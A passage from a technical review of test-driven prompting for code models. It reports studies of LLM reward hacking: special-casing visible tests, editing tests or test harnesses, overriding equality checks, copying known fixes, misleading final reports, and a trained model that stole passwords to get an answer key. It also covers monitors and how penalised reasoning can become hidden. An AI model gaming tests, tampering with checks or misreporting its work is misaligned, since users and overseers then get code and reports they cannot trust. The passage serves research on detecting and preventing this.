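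The table gives scores on HumanEval+ after two repair rounds. "Details" means the failing input with its expected and observed outputs. "Trace only" means the values inside the model's program as it ran on the test inputs, without the expected outputs or pass/fail results.

| Model | First attempt | Benchmark's tests, details | Own tests, bare notice | Own tests, details | Own tests, trace only |
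|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 69.5% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

All four models made their programs worse when they received failures from their own tests. Details of a failure did more harm than a bare notice, presumably because a wrong expected output gives the model a wrong target, much as wrong outputs in a prompt do. The trace avoids this problem because it uses only the test inputs, which were nearly always valid. It changed results by less than two points in either direction.

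On LiveCodeBench, where the problems are harder, a bare notice raised GPT-4o's score from 46.0% to 49.1%. Most of the gain came from problems of medium difficulty. The reason is that a failure means something different when most programs are wrong. Let c be the share of first programs that are correct, a the chance that the tests fail a correct program, and d the chance that they fail a wrong one. The share of failures that are false alarms is then

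**c·a / (c·a + (1 − c)·d)**

Suppose a model's tests fail 40% of correct programs (a = 0.4), roughly what GPT-4o's accuracy on HumanEval implies, and 90% of wrong ones (d = 0.9). If the model gets 90% of its programs right at the first attempt, 80% of the failures are false alarms, compared with 23% if it gets only 40% right. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern, with false alarms outnumbering real faults on the easier benchmarks. The calculation also implies that as a model gets better at writing code, its tests have to improve too, or a growing share of failures will be false alarms. Even on the harder problems in LiveCodeBench, though, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 55.8% to 49.3% when it received details from its own tests.

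### Writing tests before or after the code

If a model writes tests after the code, its program is in the conversation and can influence what results the tests expect. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied this in *On the risk of coding before testing* with five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected faulty programs the models had written for HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, a benchmark of longer tasks that use Python libraries. They excluded programs that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests because those faults were too easy to find. Each model then wrote tests either in the same conversation as the code or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test counted as catching a fault only if the faulty program failed it and the reference solution passed.

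Tests written after the code caught about 14% of the faulty programs, while tests written from the description alone caught about 25%. The most likely explanation is that a model that has seen the code tends to use whatever the code returns as the expected output. Coverage doesn't explain the difference, since both kinds of tests ran at least 95% of the program's lines on average. The tests written from the description also didn't reach more of the inputs on which the programs misbehaved, and often reached fewer.

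The models did no better when asked to reason step by step, to summarise the code first or to check their tests afterwards. Starting a new conversation is an easy improvement, but the tests still missed three-quarters of the faults, perhaps because a model that has misread a description once is likely to misread it again. The experiment included only faulty programs, so it doesn't show how often tests written from the description would reject correct ones.

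### Writing tests from explicit rules

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured both missed faults and false alarms. In their main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 programs from short requests that left out some of the rules, such as that a function confining a number to a range should reject a lower limit above the upper one. Thirty of the programs were faulty. Sonnet then wrote tests, given different amounts of information, and a model had one round to repair each program that failed. Haeri and Ghelichi judged the results using hidden tests written by hand.

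| Information for the test writer | Faulty programs caught | Programs correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 0 of 30 | 38% |
| Request only, twice as many tests | 3 of 30 | 42% |
| Request and a reminder to test edge cases | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Request and a list of the rules | 30 of 30 | 100% |

The content of the rules mattered far more than their layout. Tests written from the same rules in an ordinary paragraph caught 27 of the 30 faulty programs. When Sonnet had to plan its tests carefully but didn't have the rules, its tests caught only two.

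Without the rules, the test writer also invented requirements. On three further tasks, its tests wrongly rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written from the rules never did. One task was to convert a positive whole number to an Excel column name. The tests repeatedly required an error for the input 0, although the reference solution returns an empty string. On functions from Python's standard library, the rate of wrong rejections without the rules was 68%. Invented requirements also led to wrong repairs. A function for formatting durations should have written one hour as "1h", but the tests required "1h 0m 0s", and none of the repaired programs for that task was correct.

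Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment mostly measures the value of information missing from the requests, because the rules contained that information and the hidden tests checked it, although they take their results to mean that tests should come from a specification. Nobody could tell whether to leave out the zero minutes if the request didn't mention them. On eight tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm and the requests were complete, the models made no mistakes in 45 programs, so there were no errors for the tests to catch. A programmer who already has the rules should also put them in the prompt for the code.

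The rules can be incomplete or wrong. When the researchers removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 faulty programs. When they added a rule that listed the faulty behavior as correct, the tests still caught all 30, but 17% of the tests had wrong expected outputs. Even a correct rule can lead to a test that misses the fault. From the rule that a size must be at least 1, the test writer chose the input 0, which the faulty program rejected. The test therefore missed that the program accepted −1.

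### Letting the tests change with the code

A loop that can change only the code cannot fix a wrong test. In *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model writes tests and then the function, runs the tests, and can revise either the tests or the function in each of up to ten rounds. The agent had to fill in 455 missing functions from eight Python projects and was scored on the projects' own tests, which it never saw. The researchers compared it with mini-SWE-agent, a simple general-purpose coding agent, and with four reduced versions of their own system, one of which could revise the code but not the tests.

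| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Best reduced version | TDD-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 61.3% | 72.1% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.2% | 81.5% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 53.0% | 57.4% | 59.3% |

Revising both worked best with every model, though with Qwen it beat the best reduced version by only nine functions. The tests also improved from round to round. The projects' original code passed more of the suites, and the suites caught more deliberately broken versions of it. Writing tests first contributed little by itself. In a separate LiveCodeBench trial without repair, removing the instruction to do so lowered scores by 0.6 to 1.7 points.

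An agent that can edit its tests might delete a correct test that its faulty program fails, or change correct code to satisfy a wrong test. Yu and colleagues found such errors in fewer than 10% of the failed tasks. In most failures, as with `leave_days`, the program passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's.

Haeri and Ghelichi had less success with a similar loop. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the loop got 72% of their programs right, the same as tests written with a reminder about edge cases. They also warn that such a loop can rewrite a correct test to match faulty code. The tasks may explain the different results, since an agent working in a project can look for missing rules in the surrounding code, while a model given a short request for a standalone function has only that request to work from.

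### Wrong tests written by people

Tests written by people can also be wrong, usually because they require something that the description doesn't. The developers who wrote the hidden tests in SWE-bench wanted to check one particular fix, not every fix that would work. In its February 2026 audit of 138 difficult tasks, OpenAI found that 35.5% had tests that enforce details of how the developers wrote their fix. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description doesn't mention. In one task, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

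Five months later, OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), engineers judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200. Some of these tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. A revised version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks.

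Models can now find many overly strict tests by reading them. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol compare each task's description with its tests, and flagged the task if both models concluded that some reasonable fix would fail. On tasks whose quality was already known, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. One flagged task is to stop a date selector in the web framework Django from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The tests accept only the result "0-0-0", which the description never mentions.

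On average, the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks might have been harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the suspicious requirements and then reran 2,186 failed fixes, of which 61% now passed. However, loosening any test lets more programs through, and 29% of failed fixes passed when Claude had to loosen tests that neither model had flagged. Some of the 61% are therefore probably faulty fixes that the loosened tests no longer catch. Claude also helped flag the tests it later edited, so the rerun isn't fully independent of the flagging.

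*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a stricter standard to SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. It counts a test as too strict only if an agent can produce an alternative fix that the test rejects. Even by this standard, 1,091 of 2,265 tasks had tests that were too strict, though the two reviewing models disagreed about 128 of them. Models still had to judge whether the alternative fixes were correct.

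In test-driven prompting, the model would see that the test requires "0-0-0" and could easily meet that requirement. An overly strict test does less harm there than in a hidden test suite, but it still adds an arbitrary detail to the program.

### How to check the tests

The most reliable source of expected outputs is a program that already works. A team that is translating or rewriting old software can run the old version on each new input and record the result. *DuET* (2026) states formally that, given a correct program, predicting an output reduces to running the code. The tests will also preserve the old program's bugs, like those in HumanEval's faulty reference solutions. When no correct program exists, *DuET* has a model write code and pseudocode and takes a vote on their outputs, but the vote can be wrong if most of the attempts misread the task in the same way.

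Only a person can decide whether the last day of leave counts. TiCoder saves effort by asking the user about tests that some candidate programs pass and others fail. In a repair loop, a good time to ask is when one of the model's own tests fails, because either the code or the test must be wrong. Asking only then would miss the error in the first version of `leave_days`, where the code and the test agreed, so someone should also check a few passing tests, especially those at the edges of a range.

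A separate test writer helps if it hasn't seen the code. Tests from a stronger model can also help. In the CodeT experiments, weaker models gained a further 1.8 to 15.9 points when they used tests from the strongest Codex model instead of their own. But Liang and colleagues warn in their survey that answers that agree can still share a misconception, and a second model may well read an ambiguous request the same way as the first.

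Testers can also run the tests on deliberately broken programs, which is called mutation testing. This finds weak tests but not wrong ones. If a tool changes `end - start` to `end + start`, the test `leave_days(3, 7) == 4` fails on the changed program, so it seems to be a good test even though its expected answer is wrong.

Tests designed to reject broken programs can also become too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the creators of SWE-ABS, a strengthened version of SWE-bench Verified, inspected their new tests before using them. In 53 of the 500 tasks, they had to revise or remove tests that were tied to particular behaviour of the developers' fix. It is safer to run each test on several correct programs written in different ways, as well as on broken ones. If only one of the correct programs passes, the test probably depends on how that program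 was written.

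## Passing the tests without solving the task

A program can pass a set of correct tests and still not do what the user wanted. Sometimes the tests fit several rules and the model picks the wrong one. Sometimes the model writes code that checks for the tested inputs and returns the listed answers, which programmers call special-casing. A coding agent that can edit files may also change the tests, or the software that runs them, until they pass, which is called test tampering. Researchers call both special-casing and test tampering "reward hacking" or "cheating", although nobody can observe a model's intentions directly.

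### Telling mistakes from shortcuts

Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery but delivers orders of 40 or more for free. The prompt contains the tests `delivery(20) == 5` and `delivery(80) == 0`, but describes the rule only as free delivery for large orders. A model that makes delivery free for orders of 50 or more has made an honest mistake. A function that returns 0 for exactly 80 and 5 for everything else special-cases a visible input. If an agent writes a function that always returns 5 and edits the second test to expect 5, it has tampered with that test.

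All three programs fail the hidden test `delivery(45) == 0`, which shows that they are wrong but not why. Slightly changing a visible input gives more information. For an order of 81, the honest attempt still returns 0, while the special-cased function returns 5, which no sensible delivery rule would do. *TestJack* (2026), which describes a way to audit coding benchmarks, recommends this check. It also recommends listing the numbers and strings in an agent's code and looking for the same ones in the tests. Someone then has to examine each match, because values like 0 and standard error messages appear in both for legitimate reasons.

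Special-casing can be subtler than hard-coding a list of answers. If a test checks that bad input raises a certain error, a program can pass by converting every error into that one, including errors unrelated to the input. *TestJack* treats the record of the agent's session as supporting evidence only. An agent that reads a test file and then writes matching constants looks suspicious, but the constants could be correct.

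Tampering is the easiest of the three to detect when the agent isn't supposed to edit the tests. Software can compare the test files with the originals, then run the originals on the finished program in an environment the agent never touched. Tampering is harder to detect when the agent is supposed to update the tests, as in Yu and colleagues' TDD-Agent. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026), a study of models that update old tests after code changes, notes that a test can be made to pass by deleting its assertions. The researchers had GPT-5.4 compare each updated test with the developers' own version, and one of them checked a sample without seeing the model's judgments.

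A model can also judge the program itself. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave agents an environment where they could easily hard-code answers or edit the test files, then compared three ways of detecting this: hidden tests, model judges, and a check for edited test files. The judges were highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection very little. Hidden tests remain the best way to find honest mistakes, though, because a judge may make the same ones.

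### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating without guessing at a model's motives. It alters the tests of existing benchmarks so that no program can both follow the task description and pass. Any pass therefore shows that the model violated the description.

Each task has two versions. In the one-off version, a single expected output is wrong. For example, one task is to count the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20 with k = 3, there are two such numbers, 12 and 18, but the altered test requires three. The conflicting version keeps the correct assertion and adds a second one that requires a different output for the same input.

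Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests for 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed on the developers' fix or on the unchanged code. The models could read and edit the test files, but the prompt told them to leave the files unchanged, to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted it. They could submit up to ten times and received a report of the failed tests after each submission.

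GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, o3 passed 49%, and the eight models averaged 38%. Cheating was much rarer on the LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

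The conflicting tasks are the better measure of cheating because their tests require two different outputs for one input, which no ordinary function can return. When a single test contradicts the description, a model may conclude that the test is right and the description is out of date, as is often the case in real projects. In one Django task, the agent had to stop using two deprecated option names, but the altered test required the code to prefer an old name. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and justified this as backward compatibility.

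The models also cheated in different ways. More than 79% of the successful attempts by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks involved editing the tests, according to Claude Opus 4's classification. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Besides editing tests and special-casing, they wrote code that gave different answers on successive calls, or changed how the program compares values so that a check would always succeed. With the last two methods, a model can follow the instruction to leave the tests alone and still pass them without solving the task.

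Cheating was more common on tasks whose original versions were easier. The researchers suggest that harder tasks require an agent to spend more effort understanding the code, even just to cheat. When a task can be solved honestly, greater difficulty may instead increase cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures whether models take shortcuts on long tasks that they could complete honestly. The review reports that some models that behaved well on the benchmark's standard tasks cheated on harder variants.

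So the rates in ImpossibleBench apply to a situation that most programmers encounter only occasionally. *ALEval*, which builds on the same tasks to study whether models lie about cheating, acknowledges that contradictory tests may not represent the cheating people worry about in practice. But tests sometimes contradict the description by accident, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench did, and a test-driven loop then repeatedly prompts the model to make them pass.

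### Overfitting in real codebases

Even without cheating, revising a program until it passes the visible tests can fit it too closely to them. Researchers call this test overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that matches its training data but fails on new data. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured it on 449 bug reports and feature requests from Python projects.

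One existing system first wrote a fix for each report, and another wrote a test from the report and the project's original code. If the fix failed the test, the model had up to 15 rounds to revise the fix, the test or both. The researchers then counted a fix as overfitted if it passed the generated test but failed any of the developers' hidden tests or the project's older tests.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
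|---|---|---|
| First fixes that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Overfitted | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Further fixes that passed after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Overfitted | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| All fixes that passed | 251 | 198 |
| Overfitted | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision therefore widened the gap between visible and hidden tests, though only by three or four points overall. It made a larger difference to how often a passing fix was correct. When Claude's first fix passed the generated test, it was correct 78% of the time, compared with 36% for fixes that passed only after revision. Some of this difference arose because the tasks that needed revision were harder or had worse tests. Revision still gave Claude a small net gain of five solved tasks, since one of the eight correct revisions had started from a fix that was already correct and two other tasks went from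 solved to unsolved.

A revision can overfit to the generated test even when it isn't written to exploit it, as happened in one Django task. The admin pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation instead of JSON's. The generated test checked one ordinary value, and the revised fix handled it correctly. But for data that can't be written as JSON, the fix displayed the placeholder for an empty field, while the developers' tests require the data to appear as Python text. Nothing in the generated test indicated that the fix had to handle such data.

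Hiding the generated test from the models and reporting only whether their fixes passed did not help much. Claude's overfitted fixes fell from 14 to eight, but its correct fixes also fell, from eight to six, and GPT-4o's overfitting rate rose. Ahmed and colleagues also tried giving the models the developers' tests, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. Even then, 5.8% of Claude's passing fixes and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke something that the project's older tests check.

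These figures mix several kinds of failure, because Ahmed and colleagues didn't separate failures caused by narrow code from those caused by faulty generated tests. Some of the hidden tests were probably faulty too. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, and Aggarwal and Hu cite OpenAI's finding that most of the difficult tasks it audited in that benchmark have tests that reject correct fixes. A correct fix that fails such a test would count as overfitted here.

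Researchers disagree about how serious overfitting is in program repair. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) counts any fix that passes the tests as a success, citing an analysis that found overfitting less of a problem than people had assumed. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), which studied Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-5, found that overfitted fixes were frequent and could pass the developers' tests.

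A larger test of recent agents supports the more worried view. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure reward hacking, which goes too far because an agent can, without exploiting the tests, build two features that work alone but fail together. For a user who relies on the visible tests, though, the result is equally bad.

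### Passing tests as a training reward

Developers train many coding models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, software runs tests on the results, and training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the attempts that passed. The reward is the same whether the program is correct or merely gets past the tests. If a share h of attempts pass honestly and a share s pass by a shortcut, the fraction of rewarded attempts that used the shortcut is

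**s / (h + s)**

With h = 0.2 and s = 0.05, one in five rewarded attempts used a shortcut. If the task is too hard for the model, or its tests are wrong, h is zero and every rewarded attempt used a shortcut, however rare shortcuts were initially. Faulty tests in training data can therefore penalise a model's correct programs and also teach it to cheat.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, gives unusually detailed figures from such training. The tasks were real changes to projects on GitHub. The team had already deleted later versions of the code, which would have revealed the answers, and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. An automated review then looked for suspicious behaviour in the runs of one model, Qwen-Turbo:

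| Behaviour | Share of runs | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the software that runs them | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Runs with tampering or overfitting passed less often than average, which the Qwen team takes as a sign that its precautions had reduced the reward for these methods. It could also mean that the model used them when it was stuck on a hard task, in which case they might still have raised its chances of passing. Runs that copied an existing solution clearly passed more often.

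The team then added a monitor that reviewed each run during training and lowered the reward for suspicious behaviour. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the model solved with flagged behaviour fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved without any rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so the monitor would have seemed to make the model worse if judged by the tests alone. The monitor mainly targeted searches for existing fixes, so the result is weaker evidence about special-casing. The same monitor was also used to measure flagged behaviour, so any shortcuts it couldn't recognise would have counted as clean.

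A model can carry habits rewarded in training into other situations. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat there, and in simulated security tests it also stole passwords and attacked outside computers to get an answer key. It never did this before the training. When there was no clear grader to satisfy, the trained model appeared to behave normally. The experiment shows what can happen if a developer leaves such environments in place, but it doesn't show how released models behave.

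Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports how often the model cheated during training. Cheating here means looking outside the task's own materials for answers, reference solutions or hidden tests. It doesn't include special-casing a visible test, so the reported rates don't measure how often the model does that. In a large group of coding environments, the model earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts to cheat were far more common. In the environments that recent models shared, a judge flagged them in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, and the new model had the lowest rate.

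Anthropic also measured how often the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On shared environments this happened in 0.18% of episodes, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

Cheating rates on impossible coding tasks are closer to the problem that test-driven prompting faces. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 37.5% for that model, down from 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model's rate is still high, given that it was among the strongest in the world when it appeared in spring 2026.

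### Countermeasures and what they cost

Hiding the tests brought successful cheating in ImpossibleBench close to zero. That is partly true by design, because a model that can't see a wrong expected output is unlikely to produce it. Hiding tests also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measures this loss in newer models. Its agents worked through a series of requests on the same codebase, and the tests for the current request were always hidden. When the agents could see the tests for earlier requests, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 scored 4 to 5 points higher. The visible tests protected existing behaviour and showed which names and conventions the next request relied on.

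A programmer using test-driven prompting has to show the model some tests but can hide others. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), which applies the idea to writing instructions for AI agents, keeps 30% to 60% of its tests hidden. The hidden tests include reworded requests, boundary values (such as an order at the refund limit), and checks that a given change to the input changes the output in the right way. In everyday use, a hidden test that fails becomes visible and the system tries again. That repairs the fault, but the test is no longer independent evidence, so someone has to write new hidden tests.

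Hidden tests can also leak through their failure messages. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), which describes agents rebuilding existing apps, reports that the hidden tests could be run repeatedly against a wrong program, and that the failure messages revealed the exact text the tests required. The programmer therefore has to hide a test's output from the agent as well as the test itself.

In ImpossibleBench, making the tests read-only restored the models' scores on solvable tasks while preventing them from editing the tests. It worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them. Read-only tests can't prevent special-casing, because the model can still read the expected outputs. If the harness draws new inputs for each run, a program can't list the answers in advance, but someone has to supply a reference program or a property to check the outputs against.

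Changing the instructions is the easiest measure, but its effects vary widely. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when instructed to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and also when the prompt didn't mention passing the tests. Under the strictest prompt, which instructed them to stop if a test was flawed and not to adapt the code to pass it, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The wording made no significant difference to scores on the original tasks.

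The same change had much less effect in larger codebases. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Anthropic's instruction against cheating lowered Mythos Preview's rate on impossible coding tasks from 37.5% to 20.0%, but Opus 4.6's only from 45.0% to 37.5%. Rogero reproduces results from 2025 by the evaluation organisation METR, in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts at one task. With "Please do not cheat" the rate was still 80%, and when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had intended, it was 95%. The prompts that worked best in ImpossibleBench specifically told the model what to do when the specification and a test disagree.

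Whether a model can act on an instruction to stop also affects how often it cheats. Under ImpossibleBench's strict prompt, models had instructions to stop when they found a flawed test, but they then received a failure report and a request for another submission. Compared with a single submission, repeated feedback raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on tasks whose tests conflicted with the specification from 33% to 38%. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the run by sending a short request for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss in performance on solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

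If a test-driven loop only reports that a test failed and has the model try again, the model has no acceptable response to a wrong test. The loop should let the model name the test it disputes, and then ask a person whether the test is right. Any test-driven loop can adopt this change, but it means interrupting a person, sometimes over a test that was right.

A second model can also monitor the agent's work. Claude monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on its SWE-bench tasks, where plausible excuses like backward compatibility were harder to check. Rogero notes that penalising a model during training for what a monitor finds in its written reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning and keep cheating. In another method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that it may exploit the tests, so that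 doing so doesn't teach it to disobey instructions. This has had some success, but researchers don't understand well why it works.

### Better tests and newer models

Much of this problem comes from weak tests, which are getting easier to fix. EvalPlus showed in 2023 that adding generated inputs exposes many wrong programs, and agents now write stronger suites. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) compared a Claude agent's test suites with those from earlier methods on 41 contest problems published after the agent's training data ended. With 50 inputs per problem, the agent's suites covered 95.2% of the faults in a pool of programs that had passed the official examples, compared with 80.9% for the best earlier method.

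Stronger test suites make special-casing harder and catch more honest mistakes, but they don't stop an agent that can edit the tests. Larger suites are also more likely to contain a wrong test. If each expected output has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a suite of 50 contains at least one error about 40% of the time. A model that can't report the error then has an incentive to cheat.

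The evidence on newer models is mixed. Smaller models had the larger gaps in SpecBench, and Anthropic's rates of rewarded cheating have fallen. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a small study of four current coding agents on small projects, found that none of them marked a test to be skipped. But according to Rogero, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. Rogero also cites a June 2026 audit by the company Cursor, in which a model classified 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro as having retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

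These results measure different things. A more capable model makes fewer honest mistakes and needs fewer shortcuts on tasks it can solve, which would explain the smaller gaps in SpecBench. It is also better at finding a shortcut when the task is impossible or the answer is accessible. Anthropic encountered this problem with tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. Its staff had checked many of these training environments with older models, which failed to find some of the shortcuts that the newer model later used. About half of the environments rewarded cheating or made it possible, and Anthropic removed them from future training until it could improve them.

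## From single functions to classes and repositories

Most studies of test-driven prompting use single functions, which a test can check with one call. Larger programs have parts that affect each other. The functions in a class, called methods, share its data. Two methods can each pass their own tests and still fail together, as in this class for a shop's stock:

```python
class Inventory:
    def __init__(self, stock):
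        self.stock = stock
        self.reserved = 0

    def reserve(self, n):
        self.stock -= n
        self.reserved += n

    def available(self):
        return self.stock - self.reserved
```

One test reserves 3 items and checks that `reserved` is 3. Another creates an inventory of 10 items and checks that 10 are available. Both tests pass, but if someone reserves 3 of the 10 items, `available` returns 4 instead of 7 because both methods subtract the reservation. Only a test that uses both methods exposes the fault.

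The order in which the model writes methods matters too, since a method can't pass its tests until the methods it calls exist. In a repository, the tests also need a working environment with the right libraries, and running every test after each edit may take too long. A change can also break code in a file the model hasn't read.

### One method at a time

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, applied the test-driven loop to 100 Python classes with 412 methods, 84 of which depend on another method. The model starts with an outline of the class that contains each method's first line and description. The procedure has four steps:

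1. The model works out which methods depend on which, and puts them in an order where each method comes after the ones it needs.
2. It writes the first method, given the class so far and that method's visible tests, usually four.
3. Software runs those tests. If one fails, the model diagnoses the fault and writes a small correction, up to three times per method.
4. The model moves on to the next method. When the class is complete, hidden tests check each method and the class as a whole.

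The increments are larger than in LLM4TDD because the model receives all of a method's tests at once. Each model also generated the classes without visible tests, in three ways: the whole class at once, one method after another, and each method separately. The table compares the best of these three results with the test-driven result.

| Model | Correct classes, best without tests | Correct classes, test-driven | Correct methods, test-driven |
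|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45% | 71% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59% | 71% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49% | 70% | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47% | 68% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 55% | 68% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 50% | 65% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 43% | 63% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 33% | 46% | 74.2% |

Every model gained between 12 and 26 points. Even the best two got only 71% of classes entirely right, although more than 90% of their methods were correct. Most of this gap arises because a class has about four methods on average, and all of them must be correct. If each is correct with probability 0.91, independently of the others, all four are correct with probability 0.91⁴, or about 69%. Liang and colleagues instead attribute the gap to methods that work alone but not together.

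Dependencies between methods seem to make code generation harder. Depending on the model, methods that rely on another method were correct 2.5 to 12 points less often than the rest. Classes that contain such methods were correct 7.5 to 16 points less often, though these classes may also be longer or harder in other ways.

The gains combine the effects of visible tests, ordering and repair, because the models had none of these when they wrote a whole class at once. Working in small steps probably wasn't the main cause. Without tests, the share of correct classes was about 5 points lower when the models wrote one method after another than when they wrote the whole class at once. Most of GPT-OSS-120B's improvement came from having the tests in the prompt, not from repair. Its share of correct methods rose by almost 18 points, though only 15 of its 412 methods (under 4%) failed a visible test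 at first. The other models needed repairs on 30 to 98 methods, so repair could have contributed more to their gains. Skipping the diagnosis before each repair changed the share of correct classes by 4 points at most.

The study didn't include a condition where the model writes the whole class at once with all the visible tests in the prompt. That comparison would show whether generating one method at a time is worthwhile when the tests are available from the start.

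Models were fairly good at ordering the methods. They listed exactly the right dependencies for 72% to 89% of methods, and most of their mistakes were unnecessary dependencies, which do little harm. Depending on the model, they put at least one method before another it depends on in 3 to 11 of the 100 classes. All the models made this mistake on the same three classes, where they seem to have followed the workflow that the method names suggest, such as adding an item before restocking it, instead of the real dependencies. Software could check each order against the model's own list of dependencies, but the researchers left the orders as they were.

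*Repo0* (2026) describes a system that builds whole repositories in a similar way. The system first plans the components and their dependencies. For each component, it writes an empty outline that other code can import, then tests based on the requirements, and finally the code itself. If a failure shows that the plan was wrong, the system can revise it before continuing.

### Choosing three tests out of 68

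An established project often has far more tests for a function than a prompt can usefully hold. *TENET* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies which tests to include, using REPOCOD, a benchmark of 980 functions from 11 Python projects with an average of 68 tests per function. The researchers remove one function at a time, and an agent has to write it again.

One of the functions, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, measures how far a set of predicted probabilities is from the right answers. Its description suggests that the predictions have one column for each category. But when there are only two categories, some of the library's code passes a single column, because the second probability follows from the first. An agent without tests assumed there would be at least two columns, so its function failed. A test that passes a single column shows that the function must handle this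 case.

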